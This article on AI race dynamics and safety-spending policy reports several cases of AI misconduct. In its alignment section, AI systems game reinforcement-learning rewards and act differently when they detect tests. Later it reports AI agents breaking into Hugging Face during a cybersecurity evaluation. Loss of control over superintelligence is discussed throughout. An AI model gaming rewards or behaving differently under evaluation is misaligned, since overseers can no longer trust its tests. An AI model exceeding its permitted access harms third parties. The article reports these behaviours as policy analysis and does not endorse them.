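# International coordination on AI safety investment, and the risk that a less cautious competitor overtakes a cautious state

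## The dilemma of a cautious state

International coordination on AI safety investment is an effort by states to agree on how much the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must spend on keeping it safe. States have a reason to coordinate because a government that acts alone in making its companies spend more on safety may slow them down, and companies in a rival state with no such requirement may then overtake them.

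The worry about being overtaken already shapes policy. On 13 September 2026 President Donald Trump played down the need to check AI development because he did not want to give up the American lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

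A cautious state, as the term is used here, accepts slower AI progress in return for more work on safety, while a less cautious competitor develops comparable AI with less of that work. Either the United States or China may fill either role. Trump's remarks present the United States as the country that caution would put at risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues instead that China does not yet talk or behave in public as if it were trying to build the most powerful AI first, while the Trump administration has promised to remove regulation in order to win. On that reading, a cautious China would have reason to fear the United States as a less cautious competitor. A cautious state may be ahead or behind in AI development, and in either position it may wonder what it will lose by holding back.

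### What alignment investment consists of

Most of the safety work at issue concerns alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system may be very capable and still pursue something its makers did not want.

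This can happen even when nobody is careless. Developers train AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, and as Rendall and his co-authors explain, capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in use, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. The leading systems can also often distinguish a test from real use, and they sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

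The most feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Writers usually have superintelligence in mind, a term with no agreed definition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one: AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every field of economic importance.

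Alignment investment is the resources that developers put into making AI systems behave as intended and checking that they do. It includes salaries for researchers who study how models go wrong, chips for their experiments, weeks of testing before a release, and the sales a company forgoes while a finished model waits for its tests. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose systems. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China.

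Much of the cost is for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train and run its models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so giving more compute to one leaves less for the others.

The safety tax is the speed or performance that a developer gives up by shifting resources to safety. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Progress in capability depends on the square root of the compute used for it. If a law tripled the safety share to 15 per cent and the laboratory took the extra ten points from capability research, it would advance about 11 per cent more slowly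 at any given level of capability, since the square root of 40/50 is roughly 0.89. Under the model's rule for safety research, knowledge about safety would accumulate about 37 per cent faster. Gan assumed these rates for illustration rather than measuring them, and a different curve would change the trade-off.

### Why a government might want more than companies choose

A frontier developer pays for its own alignment work, but if a system escaped control, most of the damage would fall on others, including people in countries that had no say in the matter. Economists call this a market failure, because the developer's costs leave out some of the harm to society. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that holds back a model for further testing may lose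 customers to a rival that does not.

A second reason to expect too little alignment research would hold even if developers paid for every accident. Research has large upfront costs, and its results leak to competitors who did not pay for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point specifically about exploratory safety research, which looks for new approaches rather than small improvements to known ones. It presents the undersupply as a strong suspicion rather than a measured result.

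*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, tries to quantify the shortfall in safety investment. It models a benevolent planner who can have economic growth of 30 per cent a year from transformative AI, but only by accepting a one-time risk of human extinction when the technology arrives. With moderate risk aversion and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the planner accepts only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. Spending on safety and alignment is close to zero per cent of world output, and one estimate puts safety at 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications. The 0.28 per cent threshold depends heavily on the planner's assumed preferences, and a count of publications misses whatever companies do in-house. Even without accepting the exact figures, a government could conclude that it wants more safety work than the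 market supplies.

Governments compete with each other, as AI developers do. Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing the same trade-off between speed and safety, in which a country may hesitate to slow its own developers if it believes that other countries are not slowing theirs.

### The argument

Put as a series of premises, the case that a cautious state cannot manage alone runs as follows.

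1. Alignment investment costs speed.
2. A state can compel this investment only at home, and even there imperfectly.
3. A competitor that spends less on alignment can overtake the cautious state.
4. Being overtaken leaves the cautious state no safer, and also weaker.
5. Caution therefore needs an international agreement.
6. Each party to such an agreement gains by secretly breaking it.

Safety work slows AI development because it draws on the same pool of compute, and because testing a model delays its use. Rendall and his co-authors write that AI as capable as the best human experts is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety.

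A government's laws bind only companies within its jurisdiction. It also knows less than the companies it regulates, because developers often keep information about their training data, internal tests and safety problems to themselves. Officials have to rely on a company to tell them whether it really spent more on alignment.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, immediately replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

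A state that slows its AI development while its competitors continue would be no safer from loss of control. A superintelligence that escaped its makers in one country would threaten the others as well, so the danger depends on the least careful developer anywhere. The cautious state would also be weaker if the winner of the race gained a military advantage that the loser could not counter.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race but illustrate this reasoning with numbers. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that rates those two outcomes as equally bad will go ahead despite knowing the danger, because 10 per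 cent is the smaller risk.

An agreement is meant to solve this problem. If both states slow down together, neither falls behind, and in Gan's model both are better off. But each still has a reason to advance in secret while the other keeps its word, hoping to finish before the other can respond. Strategists call this breakout. The cautious state therefore needs an agreement, because caution alone fails, but the other state may cheat on it.

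### Two games that look alike

Popular versions of the argument often stop at "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the reasoning, notes that people who argue this way are describing a particular structure from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Whether they have the right structure matters because a similar one leads to a different conclusion.

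A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In the tables below, only the order of the payoffs matters. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Let two states, A and B, each choose between caution and racing. In every cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

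| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, and since B has the same payoffs, the only equilibrium is the one in which both race and get 1 each. Both would prefer mutual caution, which gives each of them 3, but neither can bring it about alone.

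The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner’s dilemma in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation. In the story behind the name, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) retell in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if they both kept silent than if they betrayed each other.

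Now change one number. A state that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, and everything else stays as it was. This is a trust dilemma:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. If B is cautious, A now does better by being cautious too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. Neither choice is therefore dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both states are cautious and one in which both race. A state that wants the first can end up in the second merely because it does not trust its rival.

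The games differ in whether a state would rather race alone or be cautious together with its rival. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence make mutual caution far better than racing alone, and they illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for mutual cooperation and at most 2 for any other outcome.

Abraham and colleagues derive the dividing line from what a state stands to win and lose. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. If racing against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, racing has an expected gain of 15, a quarter of the 60 points between first and second place. But a hurried, more dangerous system harms both countries, whoever builds it. If a state puts that harm below 15, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the harm above 15, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call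 a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma.

An agreement has to do different things in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone does little, since each side gains by breaking it even when it is sure the other will keep it. The agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by making a breakout likely to fail or harmful to the state that attempts it. In a trust dilemma, a state that is confident of its rival's restraint has no wish to cheat, so the agreement has to create that confidence. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could be enough for one side to commit credibly to caution on condition that the other does the same.

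Both forms appeared earlier in the study of arms races. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and so makes its neighbours feel less safe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that Jervis treated this problem both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, an older name for the trust dilemma. He argued that states can keep arming even when all of them prefer peace, because no higher authority can hold them to their word.

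## Why a law requiring alignment investment is hard to enforce

A government that wants more alignment investment could order companies to spend more. The best-known proposed figure comes from a 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. Four of its 25 authors were at Chinese universities. In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a statement that asked developers for the same minimum.

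Both calls to spend a third on safety were appeals to companies, not draft laws. A legislature that adopted the figure would have to define safety spending, choose which budget the third applies to, and find a way to check what companies report. Developers now spend far less than a third, so they would gain a great deal from any weakness in the definitions.

### What developers spend now

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they divide their compute, and it published its own figures first. Safety work used about 6 per cent of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

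That figure covers one week, relies on the company's own classification and leaves out salaries. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute is not a direct measure of effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Other measures of safety investment are weaker. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles appears very small compared with spending on more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their titles. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the count had missed a separate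 Anthropic website for alignment work, and that companies rarely publish the capability research needed for the comparison.

Anthropic also received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers assess companies' safety practices. If the company with the best grade puts 6 per cent of its research compute into safety, a one-third rule would require a very large change across the industry.

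### What would count as alignment investment

Training with human feedback aligns a model with its makers' intentions and also helps sell the product. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then reward the model for giving the kind that people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that evaluators preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to one more than a hundred times larger that had not been trained this way. Developers would pay for this training without any law, so counting it as alignment investment would give companies credit for what they already do, but excluding it would leave out the most widely used alignment technique.

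Filters that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon protect the public from the user rather than from the model, so on a strict definition they are not alignment investment. The one-third share that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors propose also covers defences against misuse and work to reduce bias. Cybersecurity is also hard to classify. Guarding a model against theft keeps it away from people who would be less careful with it, but any company would guard an asset that cost billions to make.

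Interpretability research can make a model more capable, although it seems a safer candidate because it studies what happens inside a model to reveal how it reaches its answers. A researcher who discovers why a model reasons badly can use the discovery to make it reason better.

The main cost of delaying a release is lost sales, which never appear in a budget. If a company holds back a finished model for two months of tests, its accounts show only the testers' pay and the compute they used. A law could count the lost sales too, but it would rely on the company's own estimate of them.

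Two proposals from November 2026 define capability work rather than safety, so that a law or a voluntary commitment could limit that work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They note that the simplest robust definition would treat everything an AI company does as capability work, but they reject it, partly because companies need some compute left over to improve safety.

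This approach puts the burden of doubtful cases on the company, so the rule is harder to evade. It slows the company down but does less to raise alignment investment, because the company doesn't have to use the freed compute for alignment. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a limit cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, and more than half of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

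### Relabelling

The cheapest way to comply with a one-third rule would be relabelling, which means reporting existing spending under the heading that a rule rewards or requires. Suppose a firm spends 9 billion dollars a year on AI R&D, of which 6 per cent, or 540 million, is alignment investment in the strict sense. The rule obliges it to report 3 billion. The table shows one way the firm could reach that figure by relabelling, in millions of dollars.

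| Activity | Spending before the rule | Spending after the rule | Reported as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and testing | 540 | 900 | 900 |
| Human-feedback training | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Filters against misuse | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cybersecurity | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Product reliability tests | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Capability research | 6,360 | 6,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9,000** | **9,000** | **3,000** |

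The firm reports a third of its budget as alignment investment, but 2.64 billion of those 3 billion dollars, or 88 per cent, pays for work it was already doing. Actual alignment investment rises from 6 to 10 per cent of the budget, and capability research falls by about 6 per cent. If the firm had met the rule with actual alignment investment alone, it would have had to cut capability research by 2.46 billion dollars, or 39 per cent. Relabelling lets it keep 2.1 billion dollars a year of capability research that it would otherwise have cut.

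The firm could also shrink the R&D budget used to calculate the required third. If it moves 1.08 billion dollars of capability research into an account for product development, its R&D budget falls to 7.92 billion and the required third falls to 2.64 billion. Its old alignment work and the relabelled items already add up to that much, so it complies without any new alignment investment.

An honest firm might prefer to leave capability research alone and take compute from its customers. It would then need an extra 3.69 billion dollars for alignment, because the added spending also enlarges the R&D budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) suggests that taking compute from customers may be a good way to fund alignment. In its model of a laboratory's choices during a takeoff, a period of very fast AI progress, taking compute from customer services early on came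 within 0.91 percentage points of the best tested rule that also allowed cuts in research. The result depends on assumptions, including that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute spent on it rather than the amount. Still, a law based only on the R&D budget would not account for where the compute came from.

The best measurement of relabelling comes from Chinese tax policy. From 2008, a Chinese firm could pay corporate income tax at 15 per cent instead of 25 if it spent a minimum share of its revenue on R&D and met some looser conditions. The minimum was 6 per cent for small firms, 4 per cent for medium firms and 3 per cent for large ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not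 at the other two, which is strong evidence that they were responding to the tax break.

Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, alongside items such as business travel and office equipment, so it was possible to look for firms relabelling other expenses as R&D. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped sharply. Among large firms, the drop equalled 0.8 per cent of sales, or about 26 per cent of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D on average. They acknowledge that some of the drop may not be relabelling, since firms may have moved money into real research or begun to record research they had overlooked.

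Most of the reported research was therefore real. If the firm in the table relabelled at the Chinese rate, about 2.27 billion of its 3 billion dollars would be actual alignment investment, four times what it spent before, so a rule can raise investment substantially even when firms partly evade it.

Frontier developers would probably relabel more spending than Chinese manufacturers did. The firm in the table has to multiply its reported spending by more than five, whereas a manufacturer just below a threshold needed only a small increase. Alignment research is also harder to tell from capability research than R&D is from office equipment. However, Chen and colleagues argue that China made relabelling harder by concentrating its audits on firms that applied for the tax break, and a regulator could do the same with frontier developers because there are only a handful of them.

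### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI's best-known safety pledge shows how loosely a percentage can be interpreted when nobody defines its terms. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team ten months later.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to the 20 per cent OpenAI had promised. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. According to one of these people, nobody had settled whether the promise meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and the bulk in the final year. A later investigation by The New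 Yorker, which Tech Brew summarises, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent.

In 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). OpenAI replied that it still upheld its promise of 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV reproduced. OpenAI has a partial defence, because it said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But company-wide safety efforts can include filters, product testing and much else that has little to do with controlling superintelligence.

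The pledge was also based only on the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its compute has grown enormously since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year. At that pace, a fifth of one year's compute spending equals less than 1 per cent of the spending three years later. OpenAI could therefore keep its pledge while the share of its compute devoted to safety shrank.

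### Spending is easier to count than quality

Better definitions would have made OpenAI's pledge checkable, at least for compute. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a post that Wheatley (2026) describes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Usage records show who used chips and for how long, but not whether an experiment was worth running. A company required to spend on alignment could assign weak researchers to it or choose projects because they use a lot of compute.

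More money may also achieve little if researchers lack the ideas to use it well. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors ask for a third of the budget, but write that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the main problems in time. They stress that training bigger models with more compute will not solve those problems.

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires firms above a certain size to spend 2 per cent of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes. At first a firm that fell short only had to explain why. Since 2021 it has had to hand over the unspent money or face a penalty. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared firms that the law covered with firms just outside it. Firms that had been spending less than 2 per cent increased their spending, but large firms that had been spending more treated the minimum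 as a target and cut back.

A law requiring developers to devote a third of their research compute to safety would carry little risk of prompting them to cut back to the legal minimum, since no developer is known to devote that much. A lower requirement might prompt such cuts. If the law required 4 per cent, Anthropic could cut its safety share by a third and still comply.

Fixed requirements can misdirect safety work even at a company that intends to follow them. The official who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". Anthropic could revise those requirements because it had written them, but a company bound by a statute would have to persuade a legislature to change it.

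Expert reviewers can judge the quality of a company's safety work to some extent, as they do for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France received failing grades in that index. Such grades help customers and journalists, but they would be a weak basis for a fine because a company could dispute every judgment behind them in court.

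### What a regulator cannot see

Even a good reviewer depends on what a company is willing to show. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that assessed whether the company's model Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well the model works alone had become too easy for it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR could criticise this because Anthropic had disclosed it. If a company were less open, a regulator might never learn that its evidence was weak.

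Staff know more than outsiders, but they can risk a lot by speaking out. Without the leaks to Kahn, the public would have had little reason to doubt OpenAI's pledge, but his sources insisted on anonymity, and some feared losing their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising it, though it has since dropped most of these restrictions.

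A regulator could demand better records. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company logs every use of its chips, including who ran the job, for how long, and with what code and data. Software and human reviewers classify the jobs, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that were not classified as capability research, so that outsiders can judge whether the classifications are fair. A third-party auditor checks the whole disclosure.

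Dean and Larsen think that the basic version of their scheme would fail against a determined company, and that extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a regulator could tolerate the error when enforcing a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 per cent. But it would be a serious problem for a rule on alignment investment, because it could equal all the compute a company now uses for safety. The scheme would also be less reliable if executives lied or staff hid projects from them.

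Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If other developers did the same, regulators would know much more about them. But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, so no one could rely on it unless a law required it.

### Pressure to relax the rule

Even if a government solves the problems of definition and access, it still has to keep the rule in force while foreign rivals are free to ignore it. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly France changed its view. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, arguing that European companies needed room to compete. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of its co-founders,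 a former minister, warned that the cost of compliance "could kill Mistral".

The lobbying succeeded only in part, since the final AI Act covers general-purpose models. But in early 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, and the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in carrying out the Act. Kraus attributes this shift to several causes, including American opposition to regulation, competition with China and growing evidence that AI is profitable, so it is hard to say how much foreign rivalry contributed by itself.

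Companies can also move research out of a government's reach. Moving a headquarters and thousands of staff would be slow, but a company can build new data centres wherever the power supply and politics are favourable. Frontier developers already look abroad for compute. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a manager in Tokyo to develop several gigawatts of capacity. A spending rule that applied only to research inside the country would encourage such moves.

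A government can reduce this risk by attaching its rule to sales. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it did the research. This works for companies that need European customers, but not for a foreign developer that sells elsewhere or builds models for its own government. The cautious state may fear that kind of developer most. Governments had a similar worry about banks, and in 1988 central bankers from the leading economies agreed on common minimum levels of capital.

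Some companies' safety policies reflect the same worry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. It allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

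Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. It would then also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 revision went further and separated what Anthropic intends to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the official behind the revision, concedes that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

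These clauses are reasonable for a single company, because one more careful developer may not make the world much safer once a rival has released something dangerous. Across an industry, though, they let the least careful company weaken everyone else's safeguards. OpenAI's conditions require it to stay more protective than its rival, but the rival still determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. A national law with an exception for foreign competition would have the same weakness.

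### Regulating results instead

The main response to these difficulties is to let companies decide what to spend and to hold them to a result. Lawmakers have in effect done the first of these, since none of the main laws on frontier AI set a level of safety spending as of December 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects staff who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to 1 million dollars per violation. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute bill was nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would pay for about a quarter of an hour of the company's compute. New York's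 RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to 3 million dollars for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act goes further towards requiring results. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any serious risks on a European scale and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Developers still have considerable freedom to choose their methods.

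A published plan could make a voluntary spending pledge enforceable. If OpenAI had included its 20 per cent pledge in a plan under SB 53, California could have fined it for falling short, although the two sides would have had to argue over what the pledge meant. A company can also change its plan if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic supported the state laws but argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. Its own ideas for federal legislation have met suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft of the company's bill not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

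A risk limit regulates the result directly. The government decides how much danger it will tolerate, or which abilities a model may not have without strong safeguards, and forbids the release of any model that breaks the limit. A company can then no longer comply by relabelling other work as alignment or by wasting money on it. The difficulty is measuring the risk, because, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explain, tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. They conclude that limits need large safety margins.

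One proposal would put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already produce them. The company has to explain what could go wrong and why its safeguards would work, and the regulator can reject the argument without having to prove that the model is dangerous. This makes better use of the company's knowledge, but officials still need enough expertise to recognise a bad argument. For example, an official who did not know which tests had become too easy for the model might be impressed by a safety case that rested on a survey of 16 employees.

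Audits address that gap more directly. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors propose giving outside auditors full access to a model from the start of its development. These auditors can check a safety case, and they could also check a spending report. Audits help with relabelling and hidden information, but auditors cannot judge the quality of research much better than other experts. They also need access to all the important developers, including foreign ones that no domestic law can open to inspection.

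Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Under that theory, the dispute is over what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented, so a large safety budget would not by itself be a defense. The court can also order the company to hand over documents that a regulator might never have seen.

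Lawsuits deter harm best when the company responsible can afford to pay for it. Suppose a company worth 1 trillion dollars runs a 1 per cent risk of causing damage worth 50 trillion. The expected damage is 500 billion dollars, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only 10 billion. Its financial incentive to prevent the damage is therefore 2 per cent of what it would be if it had to pay in full. If the damage included the end of human control over AI, there might also be no working court to order compensation.

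A spending rule could also support long-term research, which regulating results does little to encourage. A company that must satisfy a regulator about its next model will pay for whatever helps that model pass, but it has little reason to fund exploratory research that may help everyone in ten years. Governments could fund such research themselves, which may be why Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked public funders as well as companies to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety.

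Foreign rivalry remains a problem under all these approaches, though rules that apply only when a danger appears can postpone it. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes something similar for AI systems that do AI research. Past a certain threshold of risk, the government would reward companies for moving resources to safety research or to new applications. Until then, the rules would barely slow companies down, so companies would have less reason to lobby against them or move abroad. But the requirements would take effect when AI was at its most powerful, which is also when a government would be under the greatest pressure to let its own companies continue. A domestic rule could even increase global risk if it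 gave the lead to a more reckless developer abroad.

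## How rivalry lowers spending on safety

A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to spend less on safety, even if it takes the danger seriously. The reduction depends on the size of its lead and how much it would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned those two quantities into a simple formula, and many later models of AI races build on it. The paper describes teams of developers, but the teams can equally stand for states.

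### A leader and a follower

In the model, each team has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds powerful AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, its AI has a 40 per cent chance of working as intended and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for both teams. The lead in this model is the gap between the two teams' capabilities, not a number of months.

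Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. Enmity is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how bad it would be to lose to a rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it with a safety level just below *s* minus the lead, and winning that way is worth just under *s* minus the lead. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − enmity) × *s*, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as

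*s* − lead ≤ (1 − enmity) × *s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ enmity. The leader picks the highest level that meets this condition:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win with a level just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff just under 0.2. But it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The leader can choose full safety without being overtaken only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

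By the same arithmetic, a law forcing the leader to be safer than this could raise the chance of disaster if it is mild and lower it if it is strict. With the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, if the law fixes the leader's safety at 0.5, the follower overtakes with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 per cent. If the law demands 0.8, the follower overtakes with a level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In both cases the cautious state does worse, by its own values, than it would without the law.

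The strict rule helps only if the follower knows what the law requires and fears a disaster as much as the leader does. A competitor that thought the danger was imaginary would drop its precautions whatever the leader did.

Governments can do little about how hard AI is to build, but they may be able to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, also propose that every competitor pledge to give away part of its winnings. Suppose the winner donates half, and all the teams value a donation at 0.6 on the scale where winning is worth 1. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as one of 0.625, and a team with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the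 courts and keep everything. States would find such a pledge even harder to trust, since no court could make the winner pay.

### More teams and more information

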